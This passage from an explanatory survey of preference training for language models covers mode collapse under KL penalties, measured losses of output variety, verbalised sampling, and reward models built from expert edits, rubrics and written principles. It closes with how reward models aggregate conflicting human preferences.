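The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the estimate of α applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole output. For answers of exactly 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, γ would then be 1.06, a slight sharpening. It would reach 2 only if β were as low as 0.0057. The worked example shows the direction of the effect correctly, but the HelpSteer estimates don't show that γ is as high as 2 in practice.

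Any preference for probable text has a limit, because people rate the most probable passages poorly, a finding known as the likelihood trap. HelpSteer contains mostly requests for help, so its ratings are indirect evidence about what people like in jokes or poems.

### Concentration from the training objective

Outputs can become more alike even if the judges have no bias. If developers maximise reward with no KL penalty, the best strategy is to produce the highest-scoring output every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because the model could write only one text, however good.

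The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it often fails to, and that the fault lies in the objective itself, so better optimisation would not help. At the optimum, the probabilities of two outputs have the ratio

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ] × exp( [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β )

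Suppose the reference model gives both outputs the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. The better output becomes 1.1 times as likely as the other when β is 1, 2.7 times as likely when β is 0.1, and about 10⁴³ times as likely when β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting. At that setting, a difference of 0.1 eliminates one of two nearly equal outputs, even though the difference may be no more than an error in the reward model.

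By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that every output the reference model could produce keeps some probability at the optimum. The proof is sound, but the guarantee has little practical value when the penalty's weight, β, is small, because an output can then have a probability such as 10⁻⁴³ and will effectively never appear.

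GX-Chen and colleagues also consider outputs with equal rewards, which are common when a program marks answers as right or wrong. The relative probabilities of such outputs stay the same as in the reference model at any value of β, so a correct method that was 15 times as common as another before training is still 15 times as common at the optimum. Whether this counts as mode collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward output to have a high probability, and the objective fails by that standard. However, training has made these outputs no less varied than they were in the reference model. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* limits the general claim to common settings such as weak penalties and equal rewards.

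A real network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose training can reach only two models. The narrow one nearly always gives the same answer, is correct 99% of the time and has a KL divergence of 5 nats from the base model. The broad one gives many answers, is correct 90% of the time and has a divergence of 0.5 nats. Each model's score is its accuracy minus β times its divergence. With β at 0.1, the narrow model scores 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 and the broad one scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. With β at 0.01, the scores are 0.94 and 0.895, so the narrow model scores higher. As β shrinks, a small advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs any loss of variety.

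Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes outputs to become more alike. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the narrowing under GRPO to the standard direction, from the trained model to the target, because minimizing the divergence in that direction tends to make the model settle on one peak of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when a model is too simple to fit several peaks. If the target has several peaks, a flexible model can fit all of them with either direction.

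These arguments concern the optimum, which real training seldom reaches, so only measurements can show how much variety models lose in practice.

### How much variety models lose

In an early comparison, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF with PPO produced less varied summaries than supervised fine-tuning did, both for a single post and across different posts. But they found no meaningful difference in variety between the methods when the models followed general instructions.

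*Artificial Hivemind*, the 2025 study that collected 25 judgements per pair of answers, compared outputs across many models. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. Switching to another company's model may therefore add less variety than a user expects.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines when variety disappears in three versions of Olmo 3, an openly published model with 7 billion parameters. All three were trained from the same base model. The Think version was trained first on reasoning written by two other models, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The Instruct version went through the same three stages, with examples from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero had only reinforcement learning. The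 paper measures how much 16 outputs per prompt differ in meaning, across 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the biggest drop in variety in this family, especially when the text came from only two models, so preference training was not the main cause. DPO removed a lot of variety where a lot remained. The Instruct model was fine-tuned from the fine-tuned Think model and regained a median of 40% of the variety that model had lost, probably because its examples came from more sources. The preference pairs for DPO came from other models' outputs and judgements, not from new human choices, so the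 typicality bias of human judges can have affected them only indirectly.

The trade-off between variety and judged quality is clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. The finished models' stories became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning, so a measure based on shared words would have missed the loss of variety.

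Some of the lost variety was worthless. A base model that gives ten different wrong answers to a sum is more varied than a model that always gives the right one. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with correct outputs only. For instructions with checkable requirements, 83% of the drop in variety remained, but for a set of short Python problems only 38% did. They also cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, which found that preference-tuned models had more variety among their high-quality outputs. Stories can't be checked this way because they have no correct answer, so some of the base model's 6.9 stories may have differed only because they were bad.

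The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the researchers suppressed this reasoning, variety increased slightly for stories and for checkable instructions but did not otherwise recover, which suggests that the reasoning was not the main cause of the narrowing.

Image generators also lose variety. Chen and colleagues, who developed D²-Align, call the problem preference mode collapse. They found that reinforcement learning on a preference reward can drive a generator towards a single style or towards overexposed pictures, regardless of the prompt. They attribute this to biases in the reward model. Better reward models would help, but they would still learn to score detailed pictures higher if judges do pick the more detailed picture in most pairs.

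### Verbalised sampling

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature. In the example with three jokes, sampling whole outputs at a temperature of 2 would restore the original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But ordinary temperature sampling works on one token at a time, so raising the temperature also makes strange tokens more likely, and work cited by Karouzos and colleagues found that doing so could not recover the variety lost in training.

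Zhang, Yu and colleagues change the prompt instead. When they asked for a joke about coffee five times, they got the same pun about coffee that "got mugged" each time. In verbalised sampling, the user asks for five jokes together with their probabilities. Even if the model always gives its most probable response, that response is now a list of five different jokes rather than the same single joke. The researchers argue that asking for probabilities works better than asking for a plain list, because it prompts the model to reproduce the range of outputs it learned from its original training data.

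They tested the method on ten models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The table compares three kinds of prompt. The automatic score is an average across models and runs from 0 to 100. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One output at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
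| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, at least according to the human raters. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) is less favourable to verbalised sampling. It compared the method with a prompt that just asked for all the answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain prompt covered 92.8% of the possibilities and verbalised sampling covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, verbalised sampling was slightly ahead, at 93.8% against 92.4%.

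The effect on quality is also mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the poems, and the average barely changed, from 61.9 to 61.0, but the score for GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7. A variant in which the model reasons first raised the average to 64.7 but lowered GPT-4.1's score further, to 60.5. The paper's headline figure, a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation, measures how varied people found the poems, not how much they liked them.

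Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Users can also ask for outputs with a probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds produced more varied results. The researchers estimate that the method recovers about two-thirds of the base model's variety, which suggests that much of it remains after preference training but doesn't appear with ordinary prompts. The disadvantage is that the model writes five outputs when the user may need only one.

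### Training for variety

Developers can also change the training. Chung and colleagues (2025) modified DPO for creative writing so that a preferred story counted more in the loss the further it was from the other stories for the same prompt. Suppose judges approve of three stories for a prompt, two about haunted houses at a distance of 0.2 from the rest and one about a lighthouse at 0.6. The lighthouse story then counts three times as much as each of the others. Because the extra weight goes only to stories that judges preferred, the model doesn't learn to be unusual regardless of quality. They report that the output of their best model, which has 8 billion parameters, was as varied as a collection of human-written stories and similar in quality to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1.

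In the same year, Ismayilzada and colleagues added separate weights for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality to the preference objective. These criteria are close to Boden's definition of a creative idea. Their training data drew on more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from over 30 psychological tests of creativity. They report that their models beat GPT-4o in automatic and human evaluations, producing high-quality outputs that were more novel, varied and surprising.

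Another approach splits the KL penalty into two parts. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows, minus the KL divergence equals the entropy of the trained model (its unpredictability) plus the average of ln π_ref. The second part rewards typical outputs, just as biased judges do. Slocum and colleagues (2025) give the parts separate weights. If the entropy has weight β_e and the typicality part keeps the weight β, the exponent on the reference probability becomes

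γ = (α + β)/β_e

In the example with three jokes, α equals β, so doubling the weight on entropy brings γ back to 1 and restores the original probabilities. But true quality now enters as exp(r_true/2β), so when outputs differ in quality, the model favours the better ones less strongly than before.

GX-Chen and colleagues try to avoid that price with a method called MARA, which changes only the rewards of good outputs. The program picks a threshold for what counts as good, then finds the good output z that the reference model considers most probable. Every other good output y receives the reward

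r(z) + β [ ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) ]

If the three jokes all have a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, joke A keeps its reward, B gets 1.07 and C gets 1.18. These additions cancel the differences in reference probability, so each joke ends up with a third of the total probability. Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards. The project's web page, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports more variety with no loss of quality for language models and for a model that designs molecules.

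MARA treats everything above the threshold as equally good, so a brilliant story has no advantage over one that barely passes. It also counts each wording as a separate output. If one joke has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, equal probability for every wording makes the first joke a hundred times as common. Chung's method reduces this problem by comparing stories by meaning, but it then depends on how well a program can identify which stories differ in more than wording.

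## Expert judgement and written criteria

An ordinary reward model gives every recorded choice the same weight, whether it came from a novelist or from someone who never reads fiction. Equal weighting makes sense if judges differ only through random mistakes. But in the study of models that imitated well-known authors, experts usually preferred the human passage to a prompted model's, while general readers usually preferred the model's. Averaging the two groups' choices would produce scores that represent neither group. Developers must therefore decide whether some people's judgements should count for more. If so, they also need a way to use those judgements widely, because experts are few and expensive.

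### Hume's practised critic

The Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed this problem in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He began with two common but conflicting opinions. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, so nobody's taste can be mistaken. The other is that some comparisons are plainly wrong. Hume thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton was as mistaken as saying a molehill is as high as a mountain.

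Hume's solution was to define the standard of taste as the joint verdict of good critics. A good critic has sound sense, notices small differences, has long practice with the art, has compared many works and is free of prejudice. Hume illustrated the skill of such critics with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other tastes iron. The onlookers laugh at both until they empty the barrel and find an old key on a leather strap.

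Some readers object that Hume's essay is circular if good critics are just those who like good works. Hume could reply that some of a good critic's qualities can be checked separately, for example by asking how much someone has read. A researcher can also reduce prejudice by hiding the author's name. In 2002, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson raised the harder question of why someone who is not such a critic should care what critics enjoy. He answered, roughly, that critics who appreciate works of lasting appeal are good guides to other rewarding works. Developers face a practical version of this question, since a model trained on experts' choices may please general readers less, at least at first.

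Hume's standard also relies on a joint verdict, and there is a statistical reason for that. The psychologist Teresa Amabile found in 1982 that expert judges of creative work largely agreed. In contrast, *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study in which pairs of annotators labelled texts as "slop" (a common insult for bad AI writing) or not. Their agreement ranged from −0.15 to 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers in Amabile's tradition usually report the reliability of a whole panel's average, which can be high even if any two judges agree only weakly. If the ratings of k judges have an average correlation of ρ with each other, the reliability of their average is

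kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, one judge has a reliability of 0.3 and the average of ten judges has a reliability of 0.81. A single expert's choice may therefore be a noisy label even when a panel's verdict is reliable.

Another reason for weak agreement is that several factors contribute to the quality of a text, as *Measuring AI “Slop” in Text* (2025) points out. Two experts can notice the same strengths and faults but weigh them differently, and then disagree on the overall label. Hume accepted some differences of this kind, and thought a reader might reasonably prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

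### Can a model learn taste?

Thais Castello Branco, the founder of Taste Labs, argues that developers can teach models to do better on subjective tasks. AI Engineer's *Ending AI Slop* (2026), based on a talk by Castello Branco, recommends dividing quality into parts. It advises developers to check the requirements they can specify, avoid averaging conflicting preferences, and record expert judgements with enough context for training. Taste Labs works in this area and so has an interest in this claim.

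Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* is more pessimistic about current training. It argues that developers train models to be neutral and appeal to a broad audience, whereas the best writing expresses clear opinions in a distinctive voice. Its remedy is to give a model a strong personality, so it does not rule out good writing by machines. But it implies that a better judge of prose will not be enough if another part of training penalises strong opinions.

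A more basic objection to written criteria comes from the philosopher Frank Sibley, who argued in 1959 that no list of plain features can guarantee an aesthetic quality. Pale colours and thin lines may make one picture delicate and another insipid. If he was right, a checklist can describe typical signs of good writing but can't define it. But Sibley also thought people learn to see such qualities from examples and from critics who point things out. A reward model learns from examples too, so his argument counts against checklists more than against the idea that a model could learn taste.

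### Judging writing without obvious errors

A reward model can do well on many tests by spotting mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which tests reward models on pairs of texts where neither has obvious errors. The benchmark's developers are ByteDance Seed, a research group at the company behind TikTok, and M-A-P, an open research community.

Two creative-writing instructors planned prompts in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative and fit for publication. The researchers kept a pair of responses if at least two of three annotators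 agreed on the order, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair had no large difference in length or other misleading cue. This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

The researchers tested three kinds of judge. A scalar reward model outputs only a number for each text. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before choosing. The third was an ordinary language model prompted to choose the more creative, stylish and moving text.

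| Type of judge | Number tested | Average accuracy, both languages | Best result in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| Generative reward model | 3 | about 65% | 81.8% |
| Ordinary language model | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The preferred English responses averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, so the low scores are not due to the responses being nearly equal in quality.

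The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* gives 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models in general, but this is the English score of the best one, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. All six results for these models average about 65%. The other two models average 58%, and one of them scored 56.8% in English despite having the same number of parameters as the best model. Writing out the reasoning therefore can't explain the whole advantage. OpenAI's o3, which also reasons before it answers, scored 48.1% in English.

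The English results of two unrelated scalar models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 27 billion, are identical in seven of the eight genres and in the average, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out either model's results raises the scalar average only to 53.5%, so the main finding still holds, but the results can't be used to compare the two model sizes.

The claim that the responses are matched for length is also doubtful. The preferred English responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a judge could have gained some accuracy from length alone. Some of the genre results also rest on very few examples. One scalar model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%, and nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs of poems. If so, the first model got two right and the second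 got nine.

Although the scalar models averaged close to 50%, the best one scored 62.6%, which is clearly better than chance. With 1,200 pairs, a guesser would usually score within about 3 points of 50%. The test shows that general-purpose reward models are often poor judges of style, and that a few are much better than others.

### Learning from experts' edits

An expert's choice between two bad paragraphs provides little information about how to write a good one. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used edits instead. Their data came from an earlier project in which trained writers corrected 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, making about eight edits in each. The writers removed clichés, needless explanation and overdecorated prose. Each edited paragraph counts as better than its original. The two versions share much of their content, so the differences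 between them show what the writer objected to.

The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs in two ways.

1. In pairwise training, the model sees both versions and learns to pick the edited one. The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that the model couldn't rely on position.
2. In scalar training, the model sees one version and learns to predict the quality score, from 1 to 10, recorded for it before or after editing.

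The best model combined both methods. It was a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small network that reads text but does not generate it. The test set contained 4,729 judgements from five datasets. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Human against AI text | Two human texts | Crowd choices | Average of all five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on edits | 99.8% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
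| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 100.0% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |

The 74.3% average gives each dataset equal weight, although the largest has almost 14 times as many pairs as the smallest. Weighting every pair equally gives 70.0%. The near-perfect result for human against AI text is weak evidence of an ability to judge quality, because Pangram got every pair right without assessing quality. The average over the other four datasets is 67.9%.

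The column for two human texts is a better test of taste, since a judge can't score well there just by recognising AI prose. The edit-trained model scored well above chance, even though all its training paragraphs began as AI text, but o3 did equally well without any training on edits. The edit-trained model did no better than chance at predicting the crowd's choices. This may be because the crowd's judgements are noisy, or because the crowd liked different things from the experts. Either way, a reward model trained on expert taste should not be expected to predict what the general public prefers.

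GPT-4o scored 7.5%, meaning it nearly always preferred AI text to human text that experts had judged better. In one example, a language model preferred its own imitation to a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. It praised its version for clarity and emotional depth.

Explanations improved the larger models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 57.6% after pairwise training. The score rose to 67.3% when the model also learned to write a reason for its choice, and to 70.2% when the reasons appeared only in the training input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these reasons, following a few examples by two professional writers. The small ModernBERT model did better than all of these without explanations, so explanations seem useful but not necessary.

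The researchers then tested the reward model on new writing. They took 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama, had a model trained on the experts' edits produce 20 revisions of each, and used the reward model to select the best revision. Nine professional writers ranked this revision against the original draft and a randomly chosen revision. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.58 for the selected revision, 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Selecting among revisions therefore improved the average rank more than revision alone did.

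The writers agreed with the reward model's ranking 66% of the time, or 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with it 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% when they were more than 3 points apart. A larger score difference therefore predicts more agreement, which is not true of every reward model. But picking the best of 20 revisions is a mild form of optimisation, and the study doesn't show whether the scores would stay reliable if a developer used them for reinforcement learning.

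### How a rubric becomes a reward

Edits show what an expert would change but not why, so a reward model still has to infer the reasons. Reinforcement learning can instead use a rubric, which states the criteria explicitly.

1. For each training prompt, an expert or a language model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight.
2. The model in training writes several outputs.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each output meets each criterion.
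4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the output meets and divides by the total weight:

   r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm such as GRPO then makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable.

Suppose the prompt asks for a story of at most 100 words about two sisters clearing their late mother's house, and a model writes the following.

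> Ruth wanted the house sold by Friday. Ana had already hung her coat in the hall. "It's damp," Ruth said. "It was always damp." Behind the boiler they found a biscuit tin that held eleven years of Ana's letters, all unopened. Ruth used to say that their mother read them aloud. Ana put the lid back on. "Friday is fine," she said.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The story has at most 100 words | 1 | Yes |
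| The sisters want things that conflict | 3 | Yes |
| Something they find changes what one of them decides | 3 | Yes |
| The story does not state its own moral | 2 | No |
| It contains no stock images | 1 | No |

The score is 7/10, or 0.70. The last sentence causes both failures, so deleting it raises the score to 1. This feedback is useful because it identifies a specific fault, which a single preference between two stories would not. But this story also scores 1: "Ruth wanted to sell the house. Ana wanted to keep it. They found some letters. Ana agreed to sell." Few readers would think it as good as the corrected story. This problem follows from Sibley's argument. A developer can add criteria for dialogue or detail, but a dull story may satisfy those too.

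One way to reduce the problem is to show a judge the whole rubric and ask for a single overall score. The judge can then consider how the parts fit together, though its reasons become harder to check. Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested this alongside adding up weights. On 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the model trained on overall scores reached 0.3194, a relative improvement of 28% over the 0.2489 reached by a model trained on ratings without a detailed rubric. HealthBench is scored with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them, and medical advice has more checkable content than a story.

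Rubicon, another system from 2025, applied rubrics to more subjective tasks. Bessi (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* that its developers used more than 10,000 rubrics but only 5,000 training examples. Their 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen improved by 5.2 percentage points on humanities benchmarks and beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3 by 2.4 points. The rubrics also gave the developers finer control over style. However, success depended heavily on how varied and detailed the rubrics were.

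Creative requests often combine a matter of taste with a firm requirement, such as a word limit. If both are combined into a single weighted total, a stylish story can score well despite breaking the limit. RLMR, a 2025 method for creative writing, adjusts the penalty so that an output that breaks the requirement always scores below its group's average. Suppose four stories score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for quality, and the best one is too long. Its score is above the average of 0.65, so GRPO would still make it more probable. Subtracting 0.4 lowers its score to 0.5 and the average to 0.55, so training makes it less probable. The RLMR paper reports that the method's outputs won about 73% of expert comparisons, and that accuracy on a test of checkable instructions rose from 83.4% to 86.7%.

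Rubrics don't prevent overoptimisation. In September 2026 researchers at Scale Labs proposed a remedy called "rubric dropout", inspired by a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The quality of a rubric depends on who writes it. He, Li and colleagues used rubrics prepared by experts for the more than 1,600 prompts in AdvancedIF, which tests how well models follow instructions. For large training sets, developers more often have a language model write the rubrics. This is cheaper, but the criteria are less certain to represent what experts value.

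### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, found that rubrics written by a model can wrongly favour AI-written text over sections of good academic papers. The researchers removed one section from each paper and asked two leading models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, to write a replacement of similar length. The same models then judged the two versions. In direct comparisons, they preferred the AI section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote it and which judged it. When they used rubrics written by GPT-5.6, the AI section scored higher every time.

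The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A model could include nearly all of them by summarizing the whole paper, while a human author lost points for leaving things out on purpose. Training on such rubrics would teach a model to write worse sections.

Li and colleagues assume that the experts' sections are better and work backwards to the criteria.

1. They start with a set of instructions, called a meta-prompt, that tells a language model how to write a rubric for a given paper and section.
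2. They score the expert and AI versions with the resulting rubrics, and calculate the average human score minus the average AI score.
3. They show another model the failures and ask it to revise the meta-prompt so that the gap grows for reasons of real quality. A length limit stops it from simply adding more criteria.
4. After several rounds, they keep the best meta-prompt and use its rubrics as the reward for reinforcement learning.
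5. They repeat the process with the improved writer until the rubrics no longer find a gap.

In a first trial with eight training papers and five validation papers, the gap on the validation papers rose from −4.2 to 2.76, mostly because the AI sections' scores fell. The revised rubrics rewarded careful selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

The method needs no new human labels, but it relies on the strong assumption that the original is always better than the AI section. If an AI section were better, the procedure would treat a rubric that preferred it as mistaken and try to correct the rubric. The rubrics might also end up detecting human authorship instead of quality. Li and colleagues told the revising model to avoid superficial signs of authorship, but that instruction may not have been enough. Pangram's perfect score at telling human from AI text shows that the two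 can be easy to separate without judging which is better.

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports the results of the full training with Qwen3.5-27B, scored on a scale where human writing gets 10. After two rounds, the best version scored 9.60 for sections of papers, even on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. For stories, training raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best of the other leading models tested scored 6.8. For Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. Meta attributes this small gain partly to the limits of the Qwen model that acted as judge during training.

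These scores come from an AI judge and from rubrics developed with the same method, so human readers provide more independent evidence. Researchers who compared sections written for their own papers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18 (95% confidence interval about 65% to 99%). Readers who did not know which model had written each story preferred the trained model 19 times out of 20 (about 75% to 100%). The improvement over the untrained model is therefore probably real, despite the small number of judgements.

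Neither comparison included a human text or a competing model. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem", but the human judgements show only that the training made one model better at two kinds of writing. According to Novaknown, nobody outside Meta had tested the method by late September 2026.

### AI feedback from written principles

Written criteria can also cover a model's general conduct. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a two-stage method in which a model judges outputs according to a short list of principles.

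1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. It then criticises its answer in light of a principle chosen at random from the list, and rewrites it. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers gives the model a better starting point.
2. The new model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model reads a principle and chooses the answer that fits it better. These choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

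The 2022 version still relied on people for about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, while AI feedback supplied about 183,000 for harmlessness. The list had only 16 principles, which the researchers had chosen fairly informally.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long document, mostly in ordinary prose. It explains the reasons for the values it describes, and Anthropic expects the model to weigh those values case by case. Anthropic says that Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. A long explanation gives a model more help with unfamiliar cases than a short rule does, but it also leaves more to the model's interpretation.

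AI feedback can work nearly as well as human feedback on some tasks. In 2023 Lee and colleagues at Google used each kind to train models to summarise text. People preferred the summaries from AI feedback to those of a fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for human feedback. When people compared the AI-feedback and human-feedback summaries directly, they had no overall preference.

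Summaries are easier for a language model to judge, however, because it can check them against their source. The 14 ordinary language models in WritingPreferenceBench averaged only 53.9% on style and creativity, and several judges in the other studies rated AI prose above expert work. Newer models may do better, but Meta found that two of the strongest models of 2026 also rated AI prose higher.

When models supply the preferences, people contribute indirectly. They write the principles, and human choices have usually shaped the judging model's training. But a principle such as "prefer the more original story" does not define "original", and a model trained on the choices of readers who liked familiar phrasing may apply the principle in a way that its author would reject.

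The Meta study suggests that a small amount of human judgement can have a large effect if it is added at the right point. When models both wrote and applied the rubrics, the AI text won every comparison. The researchers then added only the information that experts had written one of the two versions, and the result reversed. The human judgement came from the academic authors, reviewers and editors who had already produced and selected the papers, and nobody had labelled any sentences as good or bad for this purpose.

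People can also check an AI judge against experts before developers rely on it. If the judge's true rate of agreement with experts is about 75%, roughly 290 independent expert comparisons are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. That is far fewer than the 33,000 prompts OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Developers have to repeat the check as training changes the model's outputs.

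## Whose preferences, and in what context

Two judges can disagree without either being mistaken. One reader wants a poem about grief to offer comfort, and another wants it to be blunt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes one common scale, so a reward model has to give each poem a single score that applies to both readers. Fitting the reward model therefore settles the disagreement, even if the developers never decided how.

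### How one reward combines conflicting judgements

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is. They prove that when there is hidden context, a standard reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last.

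Suppose 60% of readers rank three poems in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Poem | Points from each of the 60% | Points from each of the 40% | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Poem A beats B by 60% to 40% and beats C by the same margin. But B wins when rankings are converted to points, because nobody ranks it last. The reward model also ranks B first.

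1. A poem's average points equal the average number of rivals it beats. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, which gives 0.4 + 1 = 1.4.
2. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its lowest, the number of wins that the model predicts for each poem matches the number in the data. If the prediction were too low, raising the poem's score would reduce the loss further.
3. A poem with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores is the same as the order of the points.

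With A's score set at 0, the best fit gives B a score of 0.31 and C a score of −1.24. The model predicts that a reader will choose B over A 58% of the time, although 60% of readers choose A. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, equally likely pairs, and a model that can give each output any score. Real training only approximates these conditions.

B may well be the better choice, since it is everyone's first or second favourite. But it wins only because the developers sampled C. Without C, the reward model would have put A first. Other voting rules have their own faults. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options like C must let one voter decide everything. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences contains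 some rule for collective decisions. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's point that, unlike an election with a fixed list of candidates, a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes as developers collect more data.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and find information about Pell Grants (US government aid for low-income students) a nuisance, so they each lose 1 unit of benefit when an answer includes it. The other 20% each gain 10 units. The average benefit of including the information is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but if users always pick the answer that suits them, 80% of the comparisons will favor leaving it out. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit each, the average would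 be −0.6, yet the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving strong preferences more weight could let people with extreme views dominate.

Judges may have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour poem A falsely ranked B last, A would have 1.2 points, C 1.0 and B 0.8, so A would win. Paid labellers have little to gain from this, but an organised group of users might benefit.

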